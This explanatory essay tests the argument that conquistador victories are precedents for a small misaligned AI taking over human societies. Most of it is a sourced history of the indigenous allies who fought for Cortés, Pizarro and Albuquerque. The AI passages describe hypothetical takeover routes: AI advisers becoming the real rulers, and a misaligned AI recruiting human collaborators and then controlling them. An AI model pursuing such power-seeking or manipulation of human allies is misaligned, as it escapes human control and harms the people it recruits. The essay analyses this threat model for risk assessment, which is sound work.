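# Should human collaborators count as part of an AI's side in force-ratio arguments?

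## What is the force-ratio argument, and where do the allies come in?

The force-ratio argument uses history to argue that artificial intelligence could be dangerous. In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. Some writers on AI risk infer that a misaligned AI could start from a similarly small base and end in a takeover. A misaligned AI here is an AI system, or a group of them, pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, and a takeover means that it gains power over human societies that humans can no longer take back. Critics reply that most of the people fighting on the Spanish side in Mexico were indigenous. A war between two large indigenous coalitions, one of which included some Spaniards, may be weak evidence of what a small force can do.

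A force ratio is the number of fighters on one side divided by the number on the other. To calculate it, one must decide whom to count and at what date, and most of the disagreement is about those two choices.

### The three conquests

The argument usually rests on three conquistadors. The word mostly refers to Spanish military adventurers in the Americas, but World History Encyclopedia notes that it can also cover Portuguese ones.

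Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in the spring of 1519. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, gives him 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), the blog post that set out the force-ratio argument, gives him about 500 men and 13 horses. Cortés wanted the wealth of the Triple Alliance, or Aztec Empire, which had several million subjects. Its leading city, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants, the Mexica. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way inland and allied with others. He entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, seized its ruler, Moctezuma, and governed through him. Meanwhile, the governor of Cuba, who had sent the expedition, sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés marched back to the coast, defeated the newcomers and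 recruited the survivors.

By July 1520 the Mexica had risen against the Spaniards, who fought their way out of the city at night with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, an independent state hostile to the Mexica. From there Cortés built a much larger coalition, which began its final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521. The city fell after a three-month siege, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*.

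Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca Empire was bigger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic had just gone through it and two brothers had fought a civil war for the throne. Pizarro got a meeting with the winner, Atahualpa, by promising that he came in peace. He then ambushed the emperor's retinue, took him hostage, ruled through him for some months and killed him. He took the capital, Cuzco, with some of the Inca generals as allies. The Spaniards installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and raised a rebellion. The rebels annihilated four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the city. The Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

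Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, differed from the two Spaniards. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and so control the trade of the richest regions in the world. Kokotajlo reckons he had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had more support from home than the Spaniards did, and he wanted ports rather than empires. But his enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did, and he did not benefit from plague or civil war. Local allies helped all three commanders.

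### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo published his post in February 2020 through AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course and effects of advanced AI. The argument depends on the notion of an edge, which here means how many opposing fighters one fighter is worth, whether through weapons, tactics, skill or organisation. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Three small European forces, the smallest of 168 men, won control of territory or trade from states thousands of times their size, and did most of it within a few years.
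2. Their edge in technology and in diplomatic and strategic cunning was real but modest. They also knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves.
3. Three such successes, by men from one corner of Europe within about thirty years, are too many to put down to luck or to individual genius.
4. So a small force with a modest edge can sometimes take over a far larger society without first becoming stronger than it.
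5. A misaligned AI could plausibly have an edge over people of about the size that the conquistadors had over their enemies.
6. So an AI takeover would not require godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo concludes only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people tend to think, and he says outright that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI.

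The second premise is probably the one most open to attack on its own terms. Kokotajlo defended it in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, by pointing out that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, that many of the men swapped their metal armour for local cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that they came close to annihilation several times. Readers of the post quoted a military historian who estimated that steel, horses and disciplined formations put Old World armies thousands of years ahead of American ones. If that estimate is right, the conquests only show what a side with a huge advantage can do, which was not in dispute.

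Kokotajlo answers the technology explanation with a thought experiment. He imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He infers that something besides equipment must have mattered, and his self-described non-expert guess is strategic and diplomatic skill learned from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for generations, and Pizarro could study what Cortés had done. This matters for the question of allies because much of the skill he has in mind is skill at getting local people to join.

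On the third premise, Kokotajlo reports that he had never heard of Afonso on the morning he started writing. He had two cases, guessed that there would be a similar third from around the same time, and went looking for it. This is a better test than picking three cases from memory, but still a weak one, because history has plenty of conquerors to find. The post also claims that the conquistadors did not have many failures. When someone at the talk asked about this, Kokotajlo conceded that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or similar causes. He did not think they had met any major empire, so it is debatable whether they count as failed conquests.

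Kokotajlo imagines that AI's advantage would come mostly from software, through better control of military drones, better intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and propaganda. His argument included human collaborators from the start. He suggests a war between humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the second group wins and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress the people who don't.

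### The view he was answering

In a comment on his own post, Kokotajlo named Katja Grace, who had given him feedback on a draft, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as two "very smart examples" of people who hold the view he was arguing against. The summary of that view is his, and they may not accept his wording. On this view, an entity must have more power than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. Either it starts out with a great deal of power, as the United States or China would, or it grows much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI could grow that fast if an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, happened in a single place. But such an explosion would more likely spread across many places at once, so no single AI would pull ahead of the rest.

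He later named a cruder, related view "the China argument". The argument is that China is far more capable than any individual human and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to surpass the most powerful human even further to do so. Kokotajlo thinks this misunderstands conquest, because conquerors don't have to beat everyone at once. They can win a little, gain supporters and continue from there.

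Who is right makes a fair difference to estimates of the risk of AI takeover. Kokotajlo pointed to a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By Kokotajlo's account, Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance of takeover even if a misaligned AI had escaped, was seeking power and had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Someone persuaded by the conquistador case would put that chance higher. Kokotajlo has continued to give the case weight. In *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, a collection of his posts, he lists his post on it among the three to read if one reads only three.

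### What he said after reading the histories

Kokotajlo's 2020 post relied on Wikipedia articles, as he acknowledged. In the first serious objection, Matthew Barnett and others argued that smallpox and other Old World infections had destroyed these societies and that European arms had relatively little to do with it. A second textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan about equally to smallpox and to arms and strategy. Kokotajlo first added the caveat that small forces can conquer such societies at least in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading what he called "three giant history books". The dispute has limited bearing on the question of allies, because smallpox struck the Spaniards' allies, including Tlaxcala, as well as their enemies, and so shrank both sides of the ratio.

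In a later review of the post, he said it had held up very well. That verdict deserves some weight because he wrote down predictions, with probabilities, before he began reading and scored them afterwards, though he conceded that several were hard to judge. But his main source was a nineteenth-century narrative history, and the predictions were about disease, cunning and technology. None of them concerned how much of the fighting the allies did, or whether they or the Spaniards were running the war. His reading may well have answered Barnett, but it was not designed to answer the critics who ask about allies.

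### The objection about allies

The indigenous allies were Native American states and groups that fought or worked alongside the Spaniards; older texts call them auxiliaries. Kokotajlo's post acknowledges them, giving Cortés 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors and about 1,000 Spaniards at the final assault. In the discussion after his talk, he put the native share of the army at 98%. The dispute is over what these figures imply, and resolving it requires distinguishing two ratios.

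The starting ratio is the force ratio when the intruder arrives, before it has recruited anyone. Kokotajlo says that Cortés landed in 1519 with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. This gives a starting ratio of 1 to 1,000, counting only Spaniards on one side and only the city's warriors on the other. That looks high even by Kokotajlo's own numbers. He gives the Aztecs 80,000 to 300,000 warriors at the siege two years later, and 500 men against an army of that size would be a ratio between 1 to 160 and 1 to 600. More dramatic comparisons, in which a few hundred men overcome an empire ten thousand times their size, are not force ratios, because they compare soldiers with a whole population.

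The coalition ratio is the force ratio at a given battle, counting both sides' allies. For the siege of 1521, it is far from 1 to 1,000.

Mixing up the two ratios produces absurd estimates of the edge. If 500 men had beaten 500,000 unaided, then on the simplest reckoning each must have been worth a thousand opponents. Kokotajlo ran into this problem in the discussion after the talk. He said that from a list of the conquistadors' assets, he would have guessed they could take on a force ten times their size, but they had defeated empires ten thousand times larger. Another participant answered that a multiplier was the wrong tool, because a conqueror whose early gains help with later ones may keep going until there is no territory left, whatever the exact size of the initial edge. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the idea.

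The critics go further and argue that if about 98 of every 100 soldiers in the army that took Tenochtitlan were indigenous, then it was an indigenous army with a Spanish contingent. One large coalition defeated another, which is common. The fourth step of the argument, from small forces to large conquests, then loses its best example, because the conquering force was not small. A further problem for Kokotajlo is that the conquest would then be compatible with the view he attributes to Grace and Christiano, that whoever takes over must be stronger than everyone else combined. The headcount alone does not rule out that the coalition outside Tenochtitlan in 1521 was stronger than the one inside. By the same logic, an AI would need something like half of humanity behind it before it could win, and people might reasonably expect to notice support on that scale.

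Although the coalition won the war, its very small Spanish contingent ended up in control of the country. Cortés claimed the region as New Spain and, as Macmillan records, asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had fought beside him. If an AI could recruit a large human coalition and then do the same to it, outnumbering the AI would not protect the coalition's human members. A later essay, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, includes allies in its claim that a marginal superiority can be pivotal, particularly in combination with alliances. This is more defensible than a claim about 500 men against an empire, but it makes the danger depend on whether an AI can recruit allies.

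So "but most of them were indigenous" can mean at least three things, and people who say it do not always say which.

It can mean that the ratio was even. Testing this requires counting everyone who fought on each side at a given date and checking whether the ratio is near one. The answer depends on sixteenth-century numbers, which are poor, and on whether porters and labourers count. An even ratio in 1521 would also not change the starting ratio in 1519.

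It can mean that the Spaniards' edge was small. Equal numbers do not establish this, because a thousand men with horses, cannon and ships might still decide a battle with a hundred thousand on each side. A small edge would not clearly hurt Kokotajlo's argument either. He says his conclusion becomes stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, since they won with even less.

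Or it can mean that the Spaniards were not the main actors. Christianity Today's one-sentence account of the siege has Cortés retaking the capital "with new Indian allies", whereas the critic would say that the Tlaxcalans and others took it with new Spanish allies. This reading would weaken the force-ratio argument the most. If the indigenous states had their own reasons for the war, planned much of it and supplied nearly all the soldiers, then it was not a conquest by a small force and offers no lessons about one. The critic would still have to explain why Spain, and not Tlaxcala, ended up ruling Mexico.

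## How many indigenous allies were there, and what did they do?

Cortés marched inland in August 1519 with about 50 indigenous warriors. Two years later he had somewhere between 24,000 and 150,000. The range is wide because nearly every figure comes from a few Spanish participants. The most important are Cortés, who reported to Emperor Charles V in letters, and Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier who wrote his memoir decades later. Modern historians mostly have to choose among their numbers. The counts of Spaniards are much more reliable, and there are no real counts of the Mexica.

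### Mexico, stage by stage

Cortés had no indigenous allies when he landed. The Totonacs, who lived near the coast and paid tribute to Moctezuma, were the first to join him. A 2007 *Military History* article, republished by HistoryNet, gives the force that set off inland as 300 Spaniards, 17 horses, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters.

At the border of Tlaxcala, a concealed army of about 3,000 attacked Cortés's force, and larger attacks followed over the next few days. Cortés had beaten a Maya army that spring without any allies, but most of its men were conscripted commoners. The Tlaxcalans were trained soldiers, and the Spaniards were losing to them. HistoryNet estimates that 50 of the 300 died, though it lists only three deaths in the first three battles and doesn't explain the jump to 50 after a night attack. It also estimates that the porters could have carried only enough ammunition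 for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcalans then stopped fighting and offered an alliance, for reasons of their own.

The archaeologist David Carballo, interviewed by the journalist Joshua Rapp Learn for *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, estimates that this added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to roughly 500 Spaniards. Cortés claimed that 100,000 Tlaxcalans escorted him most of the way to Cholula, the next large city, and that all but five or six thousand then went home. The historian Isabel Bueno Bravo writes in *Los aliados de Cortés en la conquista de México* (2015) that Moctezuma insisted that the allied army camp outside Tenochtitlan. Few of the allies can therefore have been inside the city with the Spaniards.

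When Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in June 1520, after defeating the expedition sent to arrest him, he had many more Spaniards and fewer allies. Bueno Bravo, citing Díaz, gives 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans. Nobody counted the Mexica who drove them out. The sources disagree about the losses. Cortés reported about 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 allies dead. Díaz put the Spanish dead at more than 860, although his figure also covers the fighting of the following days. Cortés gave his figures to the emperor in the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated 30 October 1520, when he had lost Tenochtitlan and not yet retaken it.

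The coalition then grew quickly. Bueno Bravo puts the number of allied warriors at 4,000 for an attack on the town of Tepeaca in the summer of 1520, more than 10,000 for the march back towards Tenochtitlan in December, 30,000 for a raid on the lakeside city of Iztapalapa soon afterwards, and 60,000 for a campaign in April 1521. Even with 30,000 allies, the whole force at Iztapalapa nearly drowned when the defenders broke a dyke.

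Cortés recorded a muster of his Spanish troops for the siege in his *Third Letter*, written in 1522. On 28 April 1521 he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers, and a little over 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields. He put about 300 men on thirteen brigantines, small sailing ships built for the lake, and split the rest into three divisions of about 200 each. He assigned these divisions more than 25,000, more than 20,000 and more than 30,000 indigenous allies, for a total of more than 75,000.

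Díaz, who served in one of those divisions, reported nearly the same numbers of Spaniards but only about 8,000 allies per division, or 24,000 altogether. The two eyewitnesses' figures for the allies therefore differ by a factor of three.

Cortés's totals kept rising after that. He wrote of 50,000 more warriors from Texcoco, which had been the Mexica's main partner in the Triple Alliance. He then wrote of more than 100,000 allies in his camp on a single day. In a passage that Bueno Bravo quotes, he put the number at more than 150,000 by August.

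| Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, spring 1519 | 500–600 | None | No Mexica army in the field |
| March to Tlaxcala, August–September 1519 | 300 (HistoryNet) | 50 warriors, 200 porters (HistoryNet) | About 3,000 Tlaxcalans in the first ambush, more later (HistoryNet) |
| March on to Tenochtitlan, autumn 1519 | 250 (HistoryNet) to 500 (Carballo) | 5,000–6,000 (Cortés) to 10,000–20,000 (Carballo) | Cholula; the Mexica army held back |
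| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | 1,300 (Díaz) | 2,000 (Díaz) | Most of the city; no count |
| Start of the siege, May 1521 | About 900 (Cortés) | 24,000 (Díaz) to more than 75,000 (Cortés) | No count; Kokotajlo gives 80,000–300,000 |
| End of the siege, August 1521 | About 900 (Cortés) | More than 150,000 (Cortés) | Unknown, and starving |

### How far to trust the figures

The Spanish figures are fairly trustworthy, because Cortés was counting a few hundred men whom he had to arm and pay, and Díaz agrees with him. The allied figures are second-hand and rounded to the nearest five or ten thousand. Cortés wrote that there were more than 50,000 Tlaxcalans "according to the account the captains made", meaning their own commanders.

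Cortés's figures are also hard to reconcile. He wrote that more than 80,000 allies followed him across one of the gaps in the causeway on the day of his first big push into the city. But Alvarado was attacking from a different side that day with his own division, and Cortés had left more than 10,000 allies to guard a base. Subtracting Alvarado's allies and the guards from the original 75,000 leaves about 40,000. Texcocans he had not yet listed might make up the difference, but he was at least as likely to be guessing.

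Food supply does not rule out the figure of 150,000 allies. HistoryNet gives the daily ration as a little over two pounds of maize and a porter's usual load as 50 pounds, so 150,000 people would eat about 6,000 loads a day. That is a lot to carry on foot, but a canoe can carry far more than a porter, and farmers around the same lake had been feeding a city of more than 200,000. The figure is more likely to be a total for everyone who turned out, including labourers and porters, than a count of soldiers in action. The camp on the causeway held only about 2,000 people, Spaniards and indigenous servants together. Cortés quartered the warriors in Coyoacan, several miles away.

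Modern estimates do not narrow the range much. HistoryNet says that Spaniards never made up more than 1% of the final force. Dividing Cortés's 900 Spaniards by his own allied totals gives roughly that percentage, but using Díaz's 24,000 allies gives nearly 4%. The exhibition *Invasion of Mexico*, from the University of Texas Libraries, puts the number of Tlaxcalans who marched on Tenochtitlan in 1521 at 10,000, one-fifth of what Cortés reported. *Montezuma's City Destroyed*, an old popular history, says the allies at times numbered more than 200,000, but gives no source. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of allies at the start and probably more by the end.

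Figures for Cortés's opponents are even less reliable. He estimated that more than 500 canoes came to meet the brigantines when they first sailed out. Bueno Bravo gives 4,000 for what seems to be the same encounter, citing both Cortés and the chronicler Francisco López de Gómara. Elsewhere Cortés often wrote only that the enemy was "infinite", a word he also used for his allies.

### Who had reason to inflate or omit

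Nguyen's *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest of Mexico* explains that the Spaniards wrote in the style of the *probanza*, or proof of merit, in which a man set out his services to the king in the hope of reward. A conquistador therefore gained by exaggerating the number of enemies and leaving out what other people had done. According to Carballo's *Native conquistadors*, published by Oxford University Press, Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* counts the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire as one of the myths.

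It is more surprising that Cortés reported so many allies at all. One likely reason is that he presented them as new vassals of the emperor, which made each contingent his own achievement. Another is that he could excuse the army's actions by saying it was too large for him to control. In a passage reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, he wrote that he had told the allied captains to prevent the killing of people fleeing the city, but that more than 15,000 died that day.

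Cortés wrote less freely about the allies' deeds than about their numbers. At Cuernavaca, a town protected by deep ravines, a Tlaxcalan warrior found a way across and made the defenders panic. Díaz, who followed him, wrote that the man climbed across on the branches of two trees that met over the drop. Cortés gave the feat half a sentence, which the editor of the English translation calls "scanty justice". A few days later, Cortés's horse collapsed during a fight at Xochimilco, and he wrote that a Tlaxcalan rescued him. Díaz credited a Spaniard, Cristóbal de Olea, who was leading a body of Tlaxcalans. Cortés could not find his rescuer afterwards, alive or dead, and reportedly decided it must have been Saint Peter.

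Nguyen argues that Díaz had a different motive, which was to give Cortés's men the credit that Cortés had kept for himself. Díaz described the allies' contributions in more detail than Cortés did, but smaller allied numbers made the ordinary Spanish soldier look better. His figure of 8,000 per division may therefore be too low, while Cortés's figures are probably too high.

Indigenous writers and painters also had claims to press. In 1552, Tlaxcala's town council commissioned the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a large painted cloth that shows the conquest battle by battle, as part of a request for concessions from the Crown. The University of Texas Libraries hold two leaves of a related Tlaxcalan record, which went to Spain with a plea for exemption from tribute on the grounds of military service. Bueno Bravo points out that the *Lienzo*'s painters left out most of the other indigenous allies. Tlaxcalan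 pictures also show locals greeting Cortés with turkeys in 1519, when in fact there were several days of battle. The Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier and did some of that early fighting, painted it differently. Carballo describes Spanish horsemen decapitating people in their *Huamantla Map*.

Texcoco had a similar grievance. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a later historian from its royal family, claimed that his ancestor and namesake fought beside Cortés throughout the siege, and he reproached Cortés for suppressing this. Such records are good evidence that a group took part and wanted recognition for it, but poor evidence of how much it contributed.

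### Who did what

The Spaniards' main job in open battle was to break the enemy's line. According to HistoryNet, Mesoamerican armies fought in a continuous front, and an attacker won by breaking through it or getting round the end. This was difficult when both sides had the same weapons, and the larger army usually won because its line was longer. Spanish crossbows, muskets and light cannon could open gaps from a distance. The Spaniards were too few to exploit the gaps themselves, but the several thousand Tlaxcalans behind them could. The Mexica learned to be careful around Spaniards but still attacked indigenous formations without hesitation, so the Tlaxcalans sometimes dressed a few Spaniards in local clothing and hid them among their own men.

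None of this required a high rate of fire. According to HistoryNet, a musket took about a minute and a half to load and a crossbow about a minute, while a Tlaxcalan archer could shoot six arrows a minute. Steel was better than obsidian for thrusting and kept its edge longer. But obsidian was sharper, and twice a warrior beheaded a horse with one stroke.

Cortés thought that the horsemen "in reality sustained the war". During his first entry into the centre of Tenochtitlan, the defenders noticed that the Spaniards had no cavalry, drove them out of the main square and captured a cannon. Then three horsemen rode in, and the Mexica fled because they assumed that more were coming. But Cortés needed labourers to fill in the canals that cut across the streets before horses were of any use there.

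Cortés called the brigantines the key to the whole war. Each carried about 25 Spaniards and a small cannon, and together they scattered the Mexica canoes, protected the causeways from both sides and intercepted food and water. But the Mexica drove stakes into the lake bed and lured some of the ships onto them, and the city's canals were often too narrow or shallow for the ships to enter. The attackers had boats that could go everywhere only after the towns around the lake changed sides, bringing about 3,000 canoes. Bueno Bravo regards the combination of ships and canoes as decisive.

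Even the ships were largely the work of indigenous people. Spanish shipwrights directed the work and reused fittings from the ships that Cortés had scuttled in 1519, but Tlaxcalan craftsmen made many of the parts. More than 8,000 porters carried the parts to Texcoco, and another 2,000 carried provisions. At Texcoco, 8,000 people worked every day for fifty days to dig a canal more than twelve feet deep, so that the ships could reach the lake. If Cortés's numbers are right, the canal took about 400,000 days of labour for thirteen small ships. Carballo notes that the fleet could not have existed without Texcoco's cooperation.

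The same was true of the daily assaults. During one of them, Cortés had 10,000 allies filling gaps in the causeway with stones and mud bricks, and they were still working at the hour of evening prayer. Every night the Mexica reopened as many gaps as they could. When the lake towns joined his side, Cortés asked them for huts because his men had poor shelter in the rainy season. The towns built rows of houses along the causeway and supplied the camp with fish and fruit. Women from allied towns cooked for the army.

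Indigenous people also gave Cortés knowledge of the country. The Totonacs told him that Tlaxcala was Moctezuma's enemy, and Totonac scouts guided him there. Malintzin, a Nahua woman whom the Maya had given him as a slave, interpreted at his negotiations. Cortés credited her with uncovering a plot against him at Cholula, though historians disagree about whether there was one. On the road to Tenochtitlan, Moctezuma's envoys tried to pass off a nobleman as the ruler, and a Tlaxcalan told the Spaniards the man was an impostor.

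The allies also did most of the fighting, at least by headcount. In a typical attack on a single street, Cortés sent 60 or 70 Spanish foot soldiers and half a dozen horsemen with 10,000 to 12,000 allies. The people of Chalco fought their own campaign against the towns on the southern lake, which was partly why those towns came over to Cortés. He could be dismissive of his allies, writing that the Mexica fled at the sight of so many of them but would not have feared them without the Spaniards. Near the end of the siege, though, he fired two cannon at the remaining defenders and found that they suffered more when he sent the allies to attack them.

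### What happened when the allies left

The failed assault of 30 June 1521 comes close to testing what the Spaniards could do by themselves. Cortés gave in to pressure from his men that day and tried to storm the great market at Tlatelolco, in the north of the city. The attackers advanced faster than they filled the canals behind them, and their retreat turned into a disaster at an unfilled gap. In the passage translated in Nancy Fitch's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (2004), Cortés reported that 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 allies were killed, and that more than 20 Spaniards were wounded, including himself. The Mexica sacrificed their captives on the temple towers, reopened the canals and posted sentries within two crossbow shots of his camp.

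Mexica priests announced that their gods had promised that all the Spaniards would die within days, and most of the allies went home. Díaz wrote that only some 200 of about 24,000 remained across the three camps. Among those who stayed were the Texcocan prince Ixtlilxochitl, a Tlaxcalan commander and a lord from Huejotzingo, each with a few dozen followers.

For a little less than two weeks, the Spaniards held their positions almost alone. They beat off attacks on the causeways with cannon and cavalry and kept up the blockade with the brigantines, but made no real progress into the city. Ixtlilxochitl advised Cortés to stop assaulting it and rely on hunger and thirst instead. When the date in the prophecy had passed and the Spaniards were still alive, the allies began to return. Bueno Bravo mentions 2,000 from Texcoco, Tlaxcala, Huejotzingo and Cholula, together with fresh gunpowder from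 the coast. The army then advanced again, while allied labourers pulled down houses and used the rubble to fill the canals permanently.

So the Spaniards could briefly hold a siege line without most of their allies, but they could not take the city. Other factors also affected this result. The Spaniards were wounded and short of weapons, and would have struggled even if every ally had stayed. But their defense was easier because they held narrow causeways against a city that was already hungry. Two years earlier, in the open country around Tlaxcala, a similar number of days of fighting had nearly destroyed them.

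The allies had set limits before. In 1520 Cortés asked the Tlaxcalans for 4,000 warriors to use against the Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and they refused because their quarrel was only with the Mexica. Just before the siege, the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl the Younger left the army with a few followers. Cortés had him hanged, but he had no way of doing the same to the thousands who walked away in July.

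### Peru

The ambush at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532 is much closer to a case of a small force acting alone. Pizarro had 62 horsemen and 106 foot soldiers, along with native interpreters and some servants and porters, but few if any native fighters. Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed perhaps 2,000 people and seized the emperor without losing a man. An Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby and took no part.

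Native allies in the square cannot explain the Spanish victory at Cajamarca. But the Spanish won there by kidnapping an Inca ruler who had come to a meeting, and the 168 men did not hold the empire afterwards by themselves. The war that followed lasted for decades and was much more like the conquest of Mexico.

Several peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards. The Huanca, from the central highlands around Jauja, provided warriors, porters and food from 1533 onwards. Their lords later gave a court in Lima itemised accounts, which they had kept on khipus, the knotted cords used for records in the Andes. Like the Tlaxcalans, they were asking for rewards, but a running tally of men and supplies is probably better evidence than a general estimate made years later. The Cañari, from present-day southern Ecuador, helped the Spaniards take Quito in 1534. Cañari and Chachapoya warriors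 also fought beside them in Cuzco during Manco Inca's siege of 1536–37. The siege trapped about 190 Spaniards, fewer than half of them mounted, and chroniclers put the besieging army at 100,000 or more. Accounts of how many native allies were inside the city vary widely.

Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui attacked Lima in August 1536, after destroying several Spanish relief columns in the mountains. In the traditional version, Spanish cavalry charged as he led his men into the city across the flat ground by the river, killing him and many of his officers, which ended the siege. In testimony from later lawsuits, native forces played a far larger part. People from the coastal valleys fought on Pizarro's side, as did an army from Huaylas, in the northern highlands. Contarhuacho, a noblewoman of that region and the mother of Pizarro's Inca consort, reportedly sent it. These witnesses too were supporting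 claims for reward, and it would be hard to judge between the two versions from documents alone.

In 2004, the archaeologist Guillermo Cock and his team began to find unusual burials in an Inca cemetery at Puruchuco, on the outskirts of modern Lima. About 70 people had been buried hastily in shallow graves, and many had died violently. Cock connected them with the fighting of 1536. One skull had a hole that forensic scientists identified as a gunshot wound after finding traces of iron in it. Only a handful of the others had injuries that clearly came from European weapons. Far more had injuries typical of stone-headed clubs and maces, which suggests that other Andeans killed most of them.

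This supports the account in the lawsuits over the traditional version, but not conclusively. A sword or lance can kill without marking bone, so the number of recognisable steel wounds is a minimum for deaths by steel. A horse's hoof or the butt of a weapon can also crush a skull. And 70 bodies from one cemetery may not be typical of a battle in which thousands took part. At the least, the bodies show that Andeans did much of the killing in a battle where Spanish accounts had credited mostly the cavalry.

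### Goa and Malacca

Afonso de Albuquerque relied on local helpers too, but fewer of them were soldiers. He attacked Goa in 1510 largely at the suggestion of Timoja, a Hindu privateer from the same coast, who told him that the city was badly defended and contributed ships and perhaps 2,000 men. Afonso lost Goa within a few months and retook it in November with about 1,500 Portuguese and a few hundred men from Malabar, in south-west India. At Malacca in 1511 he had around 1,000 Portuguese and 200 or 300 Malabari fighters, so Europeans made up most of the attacking force, unlike at Tenochtitlan. Nina Chatu, a Tamil trader in the port, helped Portuguese captives smuggle out information about the defences. Chinese merchant captains who had fallen out with the sultan lent Afonso boats for the landing and offered to fight, but he told them to stay aboard and watch.

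## Does counting the allies make the ratio even?

Counting the allies brings the force ratio at Tenochtitlan in 1521 near even, and by one recent estimate the Mexica were outnumbered. Without the allies, the Spaniards appear outnumbered by hundreds to one. Estimating the Spaniards' advantage from the ratio is hard because the result depends on numbers that nobody knows to within tens of thousands.

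### Three numbers for the siege

A worked example could use 904 Spaniards, 200,000 indigenous allies and 300,000 defenders. These numbers are illustrative, and there is good evidence only for the first.

The figure of 904 is the sum of the horsemen, crossbowmen, musketeers and foot soldiers Cortés counted at his muster on 28 April 1521. It is a minimum, because he counted "seven hundred and more" foot soldiers, according to the translation reproduced in Fitch's *Cortés Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (2004). It also applies only to that day, since the size of his force changed. At the muster, Cortés reminded his men that they had entered Texcoco with no more than forty horses, and that ships had since brought more horses, men and weapons.

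Some accounts attribute the two larger figures to Díaz, but they fit badly with the numbers in his memoir. He put the allies at about 24,000 when the siege began. The figure of 200,000 is closer to the peak given in *Montezuma's City Destroyed*, which has the allies starting at 70,000. As for the defenders, Díaz wrote that Tlaxcalan lords told Cortés Moctezuma could send 150,000 men to capture a great city (reproduced in Fitch, 2004, *Tlaxcalan Leaders Tell Cortés about the Mexicas and Their History*). That was an enemy's estimate, and it described the empire before smallpox and before many of its subjects changed sides.

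New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* puts the number of defenders at 100,000 to 300,000. The higher figure exceeds the usual estimate of the city's entire population in 1519. Warriors from elsewhere may have joined them, but it is hard to see how a blockaded island could have fed so many.

Federico Navarrete, a historian at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, gives much lower numbers in *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521* (2021). He estimates 100,000 attackers and about 40,000 defenders, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, but warns that his figures are uncertain. The example uses the high figures because they make the conquest look as lopsided as possible, and that version most needs checking.

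### A change of side counts twice

The 200,000 allies could have fought for the Mexica, stayed at home or joined Cortés. Each choice would have produced a very different force ratio at the siege, even with the same number of Spaniards carrying the same weapons.

| What the 200,000 do | Fighters against Cortés | Fighters with Cortés | Opponents per fighter on Cortés's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight for the Mexica | 500,000 | 904 | 553 |
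| Stay neutral | 300,000 | 904 | 332 |
| Fight beside the Spaniards | 300,000 | 200,904 | 1.5 |

A defector makes the enemy's army smaller by one and the recruiter's army larger by one, so the gap closes by two. A neutral recruit closes it by one. Starting with 904 men against 500,000, Cortés would have needed about 499,000 neutral recruits or about 249,500 defectors to equal the enemy's numbers.

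For a very small force, though, the loss to the enemy hardly matters at first. If 1,000 of the 500,000 opponents change sides, the ratio drops from 553 to 262. If those 1,000 came from a neutral country instead, it would drop to 263. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the intruder's side doubling. The enemy's loss becomes important once the two armies are of similar size.

Several groups, including Texcoco, affected the ratio twice. During the siege, the people of Xochimilco and some Otomi villages came to Cortés's camp to offer themselves as vassals and apologize for their delay. Cortés called them slaves of the lord of Tenochtitlan in the letter reproduced in *Cortés Wins New Indian Allies and Strategizes How Best to Deploy* (Fitch, 2004).

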